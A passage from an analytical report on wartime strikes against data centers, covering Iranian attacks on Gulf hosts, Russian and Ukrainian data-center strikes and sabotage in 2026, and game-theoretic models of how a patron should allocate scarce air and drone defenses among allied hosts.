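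It is less clear whether the UAE's talks led to more attacks on Kuwait and Bahrain. Kuwait suffered far fewer attacks after June 17 than in the first phase, when the whole war was more intense. The 17 attacks on the two countries are consistent with two explanations. Iran may have planned about 18 attacks and only had to decide where, in which case sparing the UAE added several to its neighbors' totals. Or Iran may have been retaliating against Kuwait and Bahrain for attacking it, in which case they would have suffered the same 17 attacks whatever the UAE did.

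Good relations with Iran had also failed to prevent attacks when the war began. The UAE had restored full diplomatic ties with Iran in 2022, Saudi Arabia had reached a China-brokered agreement with Tehran in 2023, and Qatar had tried to mediate. Iran attacked all three in the first days. Oman was the target of only 22 of the 4,391 missiles and drones, and Cafiero notes that it was the only GCC state to condemn the American and Israeli campaign openly. Diplomacy may therefore protect a host mainly while a war is limited. ACLED expects the UAE's risk to rise again if Iran comes under heavy attack on its infrastructure.

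The fighting in November partly tested this explanation. ACLED had predicted in August that Kuwait and Bahrain would remain the most exposed. On November 18, after American strikes on an Iranian island, both countries said they had repelled air attacks (Al-Monitor, *Gulf nations attacked after US strikes Iranian island*, 2026). By then, Iran had repeatedly targeted American facilities in Bahrain for several days, after about two months without such attacks (Rising and Magdy, *Iran widens Gulf attacks as it fires on US base in Kuwait*, 2026).

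The UAE still suffered an attack at sea, on a ship belonging to its state oil company in the Strait of Hormuz. One crew member was missing and 11 were injured, according to The National's *Iran attacks Kuwait in widening escalation* (2026). Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Condemns Iran Attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait, UAE Tanker* (2026). One attack is not enough to tell whether Iran had moved its pressure on the UAE from land to sea or attacked the ship as part of its effort to control the strait.

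### Did Iran choose the data centers because they were undefended?

ACLED groups data centers with factories, financial centers and high-rise buildings. This group accounts for 32 of the 172 attacks. Of those 32, 29 were in the UAE or Bahrain, the two GCC states that have normalized relations with Israel and the two where Iran damaged Amazon's sites. None were in Kuwait or Saudi Arabia. If Iran had only wanted the easiest commercial targets, it would probably have hit some in Kuwait, which stopped a smaller share of the attacks on its infrastructure than any other host. But Kuwait may have had fewer commercial sites that Iran cared about.

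The Amazon sites in the UAE were not strictly undefended either, because the country operates American and South Korean systems that can shoot down missiles over a wide area. Jean-Loup Samaan of the National University of Singapore told Breaking Defense that most of the Gulf's systems are designed for missiles and rockets, and that low-flying, maneuverable drones are harder to detect and stop. Iran hit the Amazon sites with drones, the weapon the UAE was least able to stop. But Iran used drones for most of its attacks on the Gulf, and every other commercial building in the UAE was just as vulnerable to them. The gap in the UAE's defenses can help explain why the attack succeeded, but not why Iran chose data centers over hotels or banks.

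The Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American armed forces, according to Haranas. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) largely accepts that the sites' military use made them targets, and blames Washington for treating investment in them as a test of loyalty and then using them for its own forces. If military use was Iran's real reason for the attacks, defending Amazon's sites would not have diverted the drones to data centers with no military customers, because those would have been poor substitutes. But the Guard had a reason to describe commercial buildings as military targets, because the laws of war protect civilian property.

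The order of Iran's attacks is also inconclusive. The *Gulf Situation Assessment* from JINSA, a Washington think tank, describes an escalation from military bases on the first day to civilian sites on the second, when the Amazon strikes took place, and energy facilities on the third. However, according to Arab News, missiles or debris had already hit Dubai's airport and a port on the first day. Iran may have turned to softer targets after trying the bases, but a planned escalation could have followed the same order.

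Testing for displacement would require two similar data centers, one with point defense and one without, and a known date on which that protection changed. The Amazon strikes don't allow this comparison because Iran hit all three sites on one day. The UAE's redesign of its 5 GW campus, which The Straits Times reported in September, may allow it if some phases get more protection than others.

Even then, the record would leave out attacks that failed early. If Iran also sent drones toward a well-defended data center and the defenders shot them down far from the site, nobody outside Iran would know their target. The known targets would then be the data centers whose defenses had failed, and Iran would seem to have sought out weak sites even if it had aimed at strong and weak ones alike.

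## Did attacks follow when Ukraine and Russia moved computing abroad?

Iran's attacks on the Gulf states were a poor test of displacement because no data center there gained or lost protection on a known date. The war between Russia and Ukraine allows a different test. Ukraine moved its most important government data to other countries in 2022, and Russian companies began looking for computing abroad in the autumn of 2026. Moving a server to a neutral or allied country protects it even without interceptors nearby, because an enemy that bombs it there risks a wider war. If attacks follow computing wherever it goes, some should have reached the countries that took in Ukraine's data.

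### The strikes of autumn 2026

A Russian strike damaged a major data center in Kyiv in July 2026, as Antoniuk reported in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (2026). Russia escalated to a campaign of such strikes in mid-September, and Ukraine responded with its own in October. The table lists the main attacks, based mostly on NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) and on Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report.

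| Date | Target | Place | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 23 | Data centers used by internet providers | Kyiv | Internet problems for about 100,000 households |
| Sept. 24 | Data centers used by web hosting companies | Kyiv | One data center destroyed |
| Sept. 25–26 | Datagroup and Cosmonova | Kyiv | Datagroup ran on backups; several TV channels went off the air |
| Oct. 8 | Yandex | Ryazan region | Site shut down, with two supercomputers |
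| Oct. 9 | Yandex | Kaluga region | Part of the site disabled |
| Oct. 11 | Yandex | Vladimir region | Site shut down, with a third supercomputer |
| Oct. 14 | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Saratov region | Bank gave few details |
| Oct. 18 | VKontakte, a social network | St. Petersburg | Company gave few details |
| October | Federal tax service | Nizhny Novgorod region | Damage of unknown extent |

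DCD's *Russian finance ministry data center struck by Ukrainian forces* also covers the tax service strike. That strike probably happened in the last days of October, since Fortune on October 22 and Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) on October 23 listed only the other five strikes.

Kyiv's internet recovered fairly quickly. One provider restored service to most customers within about two hours, as Antoniuk reported in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (2026). Ukraine has thousands of internet providers, so losing a few sites cannot shut down the whole network.

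Russia's losses were larger. Yandex runs the country's main search engine, taxi and payment services, and cloud services for more than 50,000 businesses. Ukraine hit three of its six large data centers in four days, and the company had rehearsed losing only one. More than 30 of its services stopped working, according to Feoktistov (2026), in *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner*, and some courts postponed hearings. Udinmwen reported in *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (2026) that Yandex later confirmed permanently losing 2.84 percent of its customers' data.

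Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reported in mid-October that the strikes had put all three Yandex supercomputers out of service indefinitely. One of them was the most powerful publicly known supercomputer in Russia, though it ranked only 101st in the world in June. Estimates of the repair time range from about six months to several years.

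The two countries also gave different reasons for their attacks. Russia's Defense Ministry said Ukrainian data centers handled intelligence for the armed forces, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a Ukrainian parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity, said the authorities had seen no sign of damage to military or government networks. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, called the first strike on Yandex retaliation for Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers.

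According to NV, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thinks Russia was trying to damage Ukraine's economy. Russia's ground offensives in 2026 had failed, and it was looking for another way to win. If so, these strikes were displaced attacks in a loose sense, since strong Ukrainian defenses at the front led Russia to attack cities far behind it.

### Did Ukraine pick weakly defended sites?

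Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia doesn't have enough air defense for a country its size. According to the same report, data centers are softer targets than oil refineries, which Ukraine had already been attacking. The locations of the data centers Ukraine hit also fit the idea that it avoided strong defenses. A Russian industry source cited by Feoktistov says 80 to 90 percent of the country's commercial data centers are in European Russia, mainly in Moscow and St. Petersburg. Yet none of the six sites that Ukraine hit in October was in Moscow, where three rings of air defense protect key sites.

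But Ukraine had another reason to attack outside Moscow. Its first three targets belonged to Yandex, whose main data centers are in other regions. Ukrainian drones had also got through Moscow's defenses before. And the Yandex sites had some protection, since the Associated Press reported that air defenses near them had failed, for reasons that were not immediately clear.

Ukraine's attacks on data centers also did not clearly replace attacks on refineries. Ukraine wanted to answer Russian attacks on its own data centers, and hitting another refinery would not have sent the same message. A country with enough drones can attack both. If refineries had become too hard to hit, attacks on them should have fallen as attacks on data centers rose. The Associated Press described waves of drone attacks on refineries and did not report such a fall.

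The order of the October strikes is more suggestive. After the third Yandex strike, Ukraine attacked Sberbank instead of one of Yandex's three remaining large data centers. By October 12, Russia's digital minister had announced plans to protect Yandex's other facilities with the Defense Ministry's help. Ukraine may have switched companies because of those plans, but the Sberbank strike came only two days later, and soldiers rarely set up new air defenses that fast. Ukraine may also have wanted to hit more of the Russian economy, or considered Yandex's remaining sites less valuable.

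An attack may also have followed some of the computing that moved within Russia. Yandex advised its cloud customers to move to three other providers, including VK Cloud. A week after the third Yandex strike, Ukraine hit a data center of the company that owns VK Cloud. But that site served the VKontakte social network, and there is no public evidence that Yandex's customers had moved their data there.

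Defending one country can make another easier to attack even if no attacker changes targets. Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukraine while the country was short of American Patriot interceptors. The separate war with Iran, in which Patriots helped protect the Gulf, had drained the stockpiles. The shortage probably mattered less for the data centers in Kyiv, since Russia hit many of them with drones, and defenders prefer to save Patriots for missiles.

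### Ukraine's data abroad

In the first months of the 2022 invasion, the Ukrainian government moved its core systems to American cloud companies, and the country's largest bank reportedly did the same. *Data centre warfare* (2026), from DIESL, a research group at Aalto University in Finland, concludes that this has kept Ukraine's most critical state data relatively safe. The Associated Press reports that Ukraine also keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries.

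These moves did not stop Russia from attacking data centers in Kyiv. The remaining sites still carried internet traffic and television, reason enough to attack them if the aim was to damage the economy. But Russia could no longer destroy the government's main records by bombing Kyiv. The strikes caused much less lasting harm than Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, although it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the data abroad. Ukraine's many small internet providers and domestic backups also helped, and the targets in Kyiv were smaller than Yandex's.

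Nobody has reported a Russian missile or drone strike on a data center that holds Ukrainian data in a NATO country, and such a strike would be hard to overlook. Russia's stated reason for attacking the Kyiv sites, that they handle military intelligence, could also apply to a site in Germany or Poland. Russia therefore probably held back for another reason, most likely the risk of war with NATO.

American ownership is a weaker explanation, because Iran bombed Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March. The comparison is imperfect, since the United States was already fighting Iran but is not openly fighting Russia.

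### Russia's data in Kazakhstan

At the start of autumn, most of Russia's data was stored in the country. Russian law requires companies to keep Russians' personal data there, and sanctions have made foreign services hard to use. DIESL argues that these two pressures gave Yandex and a few other firms a captive market and left Russia more exposed than Ukraine.

On November 2, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that partly loosened this policy. A government commission may now authorize the use of data centers abroad if the Federal Security Service (FSB) agrees, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026). The permission is for temporary use, according to the Russian technology publisher Открытые системы's *Путин разрешил временно использовать вычислительные мощности за рубежом* (2026). The decree also requires private owners to reserve 10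 percent of their space and capacity for the state. The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders Private Data Centers to Set Aside 10% of Capacity* (2026) reports that the digital ministry will inventory what they have.

The reserve may push companies abroad. Customers use about 90 percent of Russia's cloud capacity, and Moscow has only 50 MW free, according to InternetUA's *Паніка в Росії* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based partly on the Russian newspaper Kommersant. If private data centers are as full as cloud services, setting aside 10 percent would use up nearly all the spare capacity. Russia's data centers total 4.2 GW, but much of that is for cryptocurrency mining and cannot host the systems of a bank or a ministry.

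Kazakhstan is the main destination, and companies are also considering Belarus. A vice president at the cloud company ITGlobal.com told Kommersant that interest in foreign sites had risen sharply, for AI systems as well as backups. Two other industry sources said some companies had begun to move their work. But an AI specialist at another Russian firm said companies were mostly creating distant backups and keeping their servers in Russia open. The head of the cloud provider Oxygen expects backups in friendly countries to become standard within five to ten years, according to Lenta.ru's *Названы два варианта действий России* (2026).

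It is too early to tell whether Ukrainian attacks will follow. Neither InternetUA nor Lenta.ru mentions an attack on a foreign host, but this is weak evidence that there have been none, because both were writing about the Russian market within weeks of the decree. Ukraine struck the Sberbank site in the Saratov region, which borders Kazakhstan, so distance would not protect every host in Kazakhstan.

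Belarus would be a better test than Kazakhstan. Russia launched part of its 2022 invasion from Belarus, while Kazakhstan has stayed out of the war, so bombing a site in Kazakhstan would do Ukraine more diplomatic harm. If Ukraine attacked Russian computing in Belarus but not in Kazakhstan, that would suggest that neutrality protects a host, but it would not prove it, because Belarus is also closer to Ukraine.

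The strikes have harmed Kazakhstan, though it has not been attacked. Taxi and food delivery apps failed there and in Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan because they depended on Yandex. A count of attacks by country would not include this harm. DIESL estimates that in 2025 about 7 percent of public-sector internet domains in Kazakhstan, and 11 percent in Tajikistan, used Yandex for email.

### Covert sabotage in countries that help Ukraine

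On the evening of September 23, the day Russia began its three days of strikes on data centers in Kyiv, a fire broke out at a Starlink ground station in Poland that provides satellite internet connections across Europe, including in Ukraine. The fire damaged the station's electrical equipment, but the systems were working by the next morning, according to The Straits Times' *Poland suspects fire at Starlink station was act of sabotage* (2026).

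At first, investigators had not established a Russian role. Germany then detained two Turkish citizens suspected of setting the fire. The Insider's *Germany detains two suspects in arson attack on Starlink station near Warsaw* (2026) reports that on October 12 the minister who coordinates Poland's intelligence services said there was "no doubt" that Russian intelligence was involved. ABC News' *Poland blames Starlink sabotage on Russia* (2026) also reports the arrests. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out sabotage in Poland. Poland was still seeking the suspects' extradition in mid-October, so no court had yet tested its claim that Russia was involved.

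This is the closest known case to an attack on computing abroad that serves Ukraine, though it involved a ground station rather than a data center. Officials and analysts also suspect Russia of targeting several arms and drone factories in Europe. The table separates what is known about five cases from what investigators suspect. It draws on *russian special services launch a sabotage campaign in Europe* (Slychko, 2026) and *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026). Slychko writes for a Ukrainian government agency, which has an interest in blaming Russia.

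| Incident | What is known | What is suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink station, Poland, September 2026 | Fire damaged electrical equipment; Germany detained two suspects | Russian intelligence ordered the fire |
| Ukrainian company's drone plant, Slovakia | Police stopped an arson attempt and detained suspects | The attempt was part of a Russian campaign |
| Military robotics plant, Estonia | A fire broke out | Russia was involved |
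| Ammunition plant near Rome | An explosion occurred | Russia was involved |
| Railway in central Poland, November 2025 | An explosion damaged the line | The explosion was sabotage |

Dragonfly, a risk intelligence firm whose figures Cole reports, recorded 194 incidents potentially linked to Russia in Europe from January to August 2026, up 62 percent from about 120 in the same months of 2025. But more than a third of the 2026 incidents involved stray military drones from the war in Ukraine, and a drone that goes off course isn't necessarily sabotage. Without them, the 2026 count would be fewer than 130.

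Arrests are another imperfect measure. The Baltic states made 89 arrests linked to 100 incidents from January 2022 to August 2026, while Finland and Bulgaria made none despite 24 incidents each. Dragonfly attributes the gap partly to how actively the authorities pursue suspects and partly to the type of incident, since drone, ship and cyber incidents have not led to arrests. Hacking or a damaged cable could therefore harm a data center that serves Ukraine without anyone identifying the culprit.

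Dragonfly's figures also show that half of the suspected sabotage incidents since June 2026 have been at defense companies or military sites, compared with fewer than one in ten before. On November 24, Britain's Defence Ministry and its domestic intelligence agency, MI5, warned companies that supply Ukraine's armed forces about the growing threat. The saboteurs seem to be targeting weapons bound for Ukraine, and there is little sign that they are looking for the servers that hold its records.

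### Why the method changes at an ally's border

Russia openly attacks data centers inside Ukraine with drones and missiles. In Poland, if the Polish government is right, Russia paid people to set a fire that it could deny ordering. This pattern is consistent with method displacement in which the risk of retaliation, rather than air defense, deters open attacks.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that destroying a store of Ukrainian government data is worth 60 to Russia. A drone attack succeeds with probability 0.8, and Russia expects no extra retaliation for attacking Kyiv because it is already at war with Ukraine. If Ukraine moves the data to a NATO country, Russia expects to lose 100 from retaliation for a drone attack there. Arson or hacking there succeeds with probability 0.3, but Russia expects to lose only 5 from retaliation.

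| Attack | Chance of success | Expected value | Expected cost of retaliation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, with the data in Kyiv | 0.8 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Drones, with the data in a NATO country | 0.8 | 48 | 100 | −52 |
| Arson or hacking in a NATO country | 0.3 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

Moving the data cuts Russia's best net gain from 48 to 13. Even if Russia tries the covert attack, the expected damage to Ukraine falls from 48 to 18, assuming Ukraine's loss equals what Russia hopes to gain. Air defenses in Kyiv would have to stop seven out of ten attacks to protect the data as well as moving it does.

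The covert option is worthwhile in this example only because the response to it is mild. NATO has never defined when such activity amounts to an armed attack that would commit all members to respond. Henry Wilkinson of Dragonfly told Cole that the threshold is unclear both to Russia and to the governments that would have to respond. Dragonfly assigns a 25 percent chance to a 2027 scenario in which sabotage leads to European cyber counterstrikes and the seizure of Russian oil tankers. If Russia expected to lose more than 18 from such measures, the covert attack in the example would no longer be worthwhile.

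There is some direct evidence that Russia changes its methods when governments block one. After the 2022 invasion, European countries expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working there under diplomatic cover. Russian officers carried out 64 percent of recorded incidents before 2022 but have carried out less than 10 percent since 2024, because Russia now uses local criminals and people it recruits online. Total incidents rose from 59 in 2023 to 177 in 2024. The war gave Russia many more reasons to attack, so incidents might have risen further without the expulsions.

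It is harder to show that the fire in Poland replaced an attack on a data center. Using fewer drones against Kyiv would not give Russia more arsonists in Poland, so it could have run both campaigns at full strength wherever Ukraine kept its data. Russia also had a reason to attack the ground station that was unrelated to the data Ukraine moved in 2022, since the station was helping to keep Ukraine online during the strikes on Kyiv. Russia uses covert methods inside Ukraine too. In January 2024, hackers disrupted a data center there that served several state-owned companies.

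The evidence for displacement would be stronger if saboteurs had attacked the European sites that hold Ukraine's data, and if such attacks had become more common after 2022 than attacks on similar sites without Ukrainian data. Neither Cole nor Slychko names a data center among the targets. That is consistent with the example, because a net gain of 13 is small and Russia has many other things to attack. But saboteurs may also not know where the data is, or victims may not have disclosed hacks.

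### A short test with unusual hosts

Ukraine's data has been abroad for more than four years, but Russia only began striking data centers regularly in September 2026. Before then, the lack of attacks on foreign hosts may show only that Russia had little interest in data centers. The relevant period is less than three months for Ukraine's hosts and even shorter for Russia's.

NATO membership also makes the European countries hosting Ukraine's computing unusually hard to attack openly. Host countries without a firm defense guarantee, such as those in the Gulf, can't count on the same restraint. Like the Gulf states, Kazakhstan has no NATO protection, but its neutrality gives Ukraine a separate reason not to attack it.

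Much of the computing that Russia has moved abroad is also a poor target because it is backup. Destroying a backup in Kazakhstan disrupts nothing while the original in Russia still works. The backup becomes worth attacking once the original is gone, so Ukraine's incentive to attack foreign hosts would grow with each successful strike inside Russia.

AI training would be harder to move than government records. A ministry can copy its records to another country within weeks, and a company can do the same with a trained AI model because the model is a set of files. The tens of thousands of chips that trained the model take much longer to replace. Yandex could have kept copies of its models abroad and still lost the three supercomputers it used to train them.

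## Should a patron defend every host or only a few?

Chips are harder to move than Ukraine's records, which it could copy into countries that Russia did not want to bomb. A patron whose allies house chips must therefore decide where to put its defenses, and it rarely has enough for every site. It should concentrate scarce interceptors on the few sites an adversary most wants to hit, and give every host the defenses that cost little to copy. But hosts without interceptors may then carry more of the risk, and they can make a deal with the adversary or refuse to house the chips.

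### Dividing a small budget

In the earlier example, the data centers of hosts A, B and C are worth 100, 60 and 30 to an adversary. An attack succeeds with probability 0.8, and each unit of air defense halves that chance at one site. If the patron has three units and gives one to each host, the adversary's expected gains are 40 from A, 24 from B and 12 from C, so it attacks A. If the patron instead puts two units at A and one at B, the gains are 20, 24 and 24. The adversary's best gain falls from 40 to 24, although C has no defenses.

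The rule is to defend the most attractive target until it is no more attractive to the adversary than the second, then defend both until they are no more attractive than the third, and so on until the money runs out. Sites the adversary would not choose anyway get nothing.

| Units | Best division (A, B, C) | Adversary's best gain | Best gain if every host gets the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 80 | 80 |
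| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 48 | – |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 40 | – |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 24 | 40 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 24 | – |
| 5 | 2, 2, 1 | 20 | – |
| 6 | 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 20 |

The fourth unit achieves nothing because B and C tie at 24 and the patron can lower only one of them. Even if the patron could divide its units finely, for example by moving single launchers, it would give C nothing until its budget exceeded about 2.7 units.

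If the adversary has an outside option worth 30, dividing three units unevenly deters it from attacking any data center, while dividing them evenly leaves A open to attack. The advantage of the uneven division shrinks if the adversary can strike more than once. Compared with the even division, it cuts expected damage by 40 percent with one attack, 25 percent with two attacks on different sites, and about 11 percent with three.

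### When the alliance has more to lose at another site

So far we have assumed that the alliance loses exactly what the adversary gains. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, dropped this assumption and found that the defender should still minimize the attacker's best gain. If several sites then offer the attacker that same gain, the attacker strikes the one whose loss harms the defender least.

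The earlier example of the payment systems in B helps explain this result. A successful attack would cost the alliance 50 at A and 120 at B, so placing one unit of defense at A raised the alliance's expected loss from 40 to 96 because the adversary attacked B instead. If the patron can split the unit, it can put about 87 percent at A and 13 percent at B, so that the adversary expects to gain about 44 from attacking either. If the patron then shifts slightly more from A to B, the adversary attacks A, and the alliance expects to lose only 22.

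That plan works only if the patron knows precisely what the adversary wants. If the adversary values B slightly more than the patron thinks, it attacks B and the expected loss is about 88.

### When the patron does not know what the adversary wants

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender that divides its resources among several places. The defender knows what it would lose at each place but has only a probability distribution over the attacker's values. The attacker sees the division and attacks the place where its value multiplied by the chance of success is highest. Spending more on a place always lowers the chance of success there, but by less each time and never to zero.

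They found that the defender should sometimes leave a place undefended. Bier's *Choosing What to Protect* (2005), a draft summary of the same model, explains that this can be right even if an attack there would certainly succeed, because an attacker is unlikely to choose a place worth much less than the others.

Bier and colleagues found cases in which a defender would refuse extra protection for a site, even if it were free, because it would shift too much risk to other sites. In the payment-system example, a patron that has one unit and can use it only at A should leave slightly more than a quarter of it unused. The adversary then still targets A, and the alliance's expected loss is about 24 instead of 96.

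The less certain a patron is about which hosts the adversary values most, the stronger the case for spreading its defenses. Suppose the patron thinks the adversary values A, B and C at either 100, 60 and 30 or 30, 60 and 100, and the alliance always loses what the adversary gains. With two units at A and one at B, the expected damage is 24 if the first ranking is true and 80 if the second is. With one unit at each site, it is 40 either way. The patron should therefore concentrate its defenses at A and B only if the chance that the second ranking is true is below about 29 percent. If it had no idea which ranking was true, it would need five units to guarantee expected damage of no more than 24, which three units can achieve when it knows the ranking.

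The patron can also misjudge the adversary by measuring the wrong things. In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) applied the model to ten American urban areas. They invented two experts, had each rank the areas by attractiveness to terrorists, and used the rankings to infer what an attacker would care about. One expert ranked Houston fourth and Philadelphia last. When the model included only property losses and population, Houston received modest funding and Philadelphia received a relatively large share. Adding air departures and bridge traffic largely corrected the error. A patron that knows only each data center's size in megawatts could make a similar mistake if the adversary cares about which army or bank uses it.

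Defending every site stops making sense when there are many similar ones. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a successful attack on any of several identical sites would cost the alliance $10 billion, and that halving the chance of success at one site, from 80% to 40%, costs $500 million. Defending all but one achieves nothing, because the adversary attacks the undefended one. Defending all of them cuts the expected loss by $4 billion, which is worthwhile only if there are fewer than eight sites. Bier concludes that a defender with many equally attractive targets should either defend none or make attacks less attractive in general. If one target is clearly more attractive than the others, it may be worth defending alone.

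But political pressure among allies favors spreading defenses more widely. Bier cites the American formula for terrorism grants, which guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of the total and divided 40 percent of the money equally, regardless of risk. A separate program for the cities at highest risk grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. Bier thinks a single decision-maker should set defenses, but these grants nominally had one and still followed local demands. Allies deciding together which data centers to protect would face the same pressure, with less authority to resist it.

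### Should the patron announce its choices?

Bier and colleagues found that the defender does better when the attacker can see its defenses. A defender that moves first and in public can steer the attacker to a less harmful target or persuade it not to attack. If the defender keeps its choices secret, the attacker goes to the target it most prefers.

The most relevant of the exceptions Bier lists is that some defenses cannot be finely divided. The United States cannot put half an air marshal on a flight, so it hides which flights have one. A patron with a single unit of air defense faces the same problem. If the unit is visibly at A, the adversary attacks B and gains 48. If the patron hides the unit, and the adversary knows only that there is a seven-in-eight chance it is at A and a one-in-eight chance it is at B, the adversary expects to gain 45 from attacking either. A visible unit divided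 finely between them would hold that gain to about 44, so secrecy partly makes up for the patron's inability to divide the unit.

An adversary that sees a patron surround one data center with launchers may also infer that the site does something important. Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) examines a related dilemma in which the defender knows that a site is weak but the attacker does not. Spending heavily there makes the site safer but may reveal the weakness.

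### The scarcity of missile interceptors

Defending every host would depend on interceptors that can stop ballistic missiles. The main American ones are the Patriot and THAAD, which works at higher altitudes. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, an analysis for CSIS, Park sees no good alternative to them because the navy's ships are generally too far away. Park put American stocks after the first rounds of the war with Iran at under 1,000 Patriot interceptors and about 250 for THAAD. The war had used about 1,500 Patriot interceptors, according to an August Associated Press report published by Gulf News, *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* (2026).

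The remaining stock could not protect the Gulf through another war like the last one. Iran had fired about 1,400 missiles at the Gulf states by April 7. If defenders used two interceptors for each, 1,000 Patriots would be enough for 500 missiles.

These are outside estimates, since the American military does not publish the size of its stocks. President Trump said that supplies were sufficient but that he would like more of the most sophisticated weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has dismissed worries about supplies.

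Production cannot close the gap quickly. The Economist's *What happens when interceptor missiles run out* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the United States will need until 2029 to rebuild its Patriot stocks, even if Congress approves a very large spending increase. Replacing 1,500 interceptors in about three years means adding roughly 500 a year, if no other war uses them up. Nineteen countries rely on Patriot, and Switzerland expects its order up to seven years late. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, cannot guarantee delivery dates because the Pentagon can divert the missiles. A host that offers to buy its own missile defenses therefore still depends on the patron's priorities.

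Attacking is also cheaper than defending. In the opening days of the war, Iran fired 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and 541 drones at the UAE. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center estimated that these weapons cost Iran $177 million to $360 million and that stopping them cost $1.45 billion to $2.28 billion, according to Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* (2026). On drones alone, the UAE spent $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spent.

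### Who went without

The war forced the United States and its partners to choose what to protect. The Jerusalem Post reported a JINSA estimate from early in the war that the UAE and Kuwait may have used about 75 percent of their Patriot stocks and Bahrain 87 percent. Gulf governments asked Washington for faster resupply. American officials promised a task force, but two regional officials said help was arriving too slowly, according to CBS News' *Arab states running dangerously low on interceptors*. General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, publicly rejected concerns about supply, though American media later reported that he had raised them himself. Middle East Eye's *Interceptor shortage could force Gulf states to be selective in their targets* (2026) reports that the Gulf states were so short of interceptors that they needed to choose which missiles and drones to shoot down.

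A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Israel fired fewer than 100 of its Arrow interceptors and about 90 of a shorter-range type. Grieco concluded that the United States had taken on most of the missile defense while Israel saved its own stock. The United States was thus already defending its allies unequally. Grieco put the remaining American THAAD interceptors at roughly 200, somewhat below Park's figure.

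In July, NBC News reported that American commanders were letting some Iranian missiles and drones through to save interceptors. This is preferential defense, in which a defender accepts some hits so that it can prevent worse ones. Two summaries of the report differ on which weapons commanders let through. The Yeshiva World's *MUNITIONS RUNNING LOW* (2026) describes weapons that were off course or unlikely to strike American forces. The Chinese newspaper Global Times (2026) adds that the weapons also did not threaten regional allies. An allied data center is much more exposed if commanders did not apply that second condition. Global Times also reports that some of the weapons hit abandoned buildings, empty land and unstaffed American bases, and that officials admitted the practice was risky. Israel, too, often lets weapons land in open areas.

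Protecting the Gulf also left other allies exposed. The United States moved interceptors from Europe to the Middle East, and an American defense official told the Associated Press that the shortage in Europe was "beyond critical". A NATO spokesperson denied this and said the alliance had enough to defend itself and help Ukraine. Ukraine's shortage is clearer. President Zelenskyy said in NPR's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026) that Ukraine shot down only one of 27 Russian ballistic missiles during an attack on August 1 because it had no Patriot interceptors. American transfers to Ukraine had also reduced the stock of interceptors, but Ed Arnold of RUSI told the Associated Press that the war with Iran was the tipping point.

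A patron must also keep interceptors for its own wars. Park warns that the shortage weakens American readiness for a conflict with China. A Heritage Foundation study cited by The Economist estimated that the United States would run out of interceptors within days in such a war. Defending every host's data centers against ballistic missiles is therefore unrealistic for the next few years, even if it would be the best strategy in theory.

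### What a patron can give to every host

Drones, which caused the damage at Amazon's Gulf sites and at many of Kyiv's data centers, are a different problem. CSIS reports that Ukraine's interceptor drones, small aircraft that destroy attacking drones, cost between $2,000 and $4,000 each and succeed more than 60 percent of the time. If each attempt is independent, sending three interceptors at each attacking drone would stop about 94 percent of them. Three interceptors cost at most $12,000, while an Iranian attack drone costs at least $20,000. Ukraine was producing nearly 950 interceptors a day in December 2025. Iran launched 867 drones on March 1, the heaviest day of the Gulf campaign, so meeting each one with three interceptors would have taken less than three days of Ukrainian production.

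Crews and sensors are harder to supply than defensive drones. CSIS stresses the need for trained operators, shared tracking software and communications that survive jamming. Each host would need its own teams near the sites. An adversary that finds drones ineffective may switch to ballistic missiles, which cost $1 million to $2 million each, so cheap drone defense would at least make attacks more expensive.

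Other defenses are cheap to extend to more hosts because most of the cost is in the first copy. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell 2007) distinguishes resources that protect a single site from those that can protect every site, such as border defense, intelligence and operations against the attackers. In the example with A, B and C, a measure that halves an attack's chance of success everywhere cuts the adversary's gains to 40, 24 and 12. If the measure costs one unit, the patron can spend its other two at A and B and hold the adversary to 20, compared with 24 using only separate defenses. If it costs two units, the results are equal. With more hosts, the shared measure would be even more attractive.

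| Defense | Cost of covering one more host | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptors | $4–5 million a shot, from a shared stock | Stocks will not recover before about 2029 |
| Interceptor drones | $2,000–4,000 each | Every site needs crews and sensors |
| Warning of launches | Low once the sensors exist | People can take shelter, but buildings cannot |
| Software fixes and threat reports | Low once experts have written them | Staff at each site must act on them |
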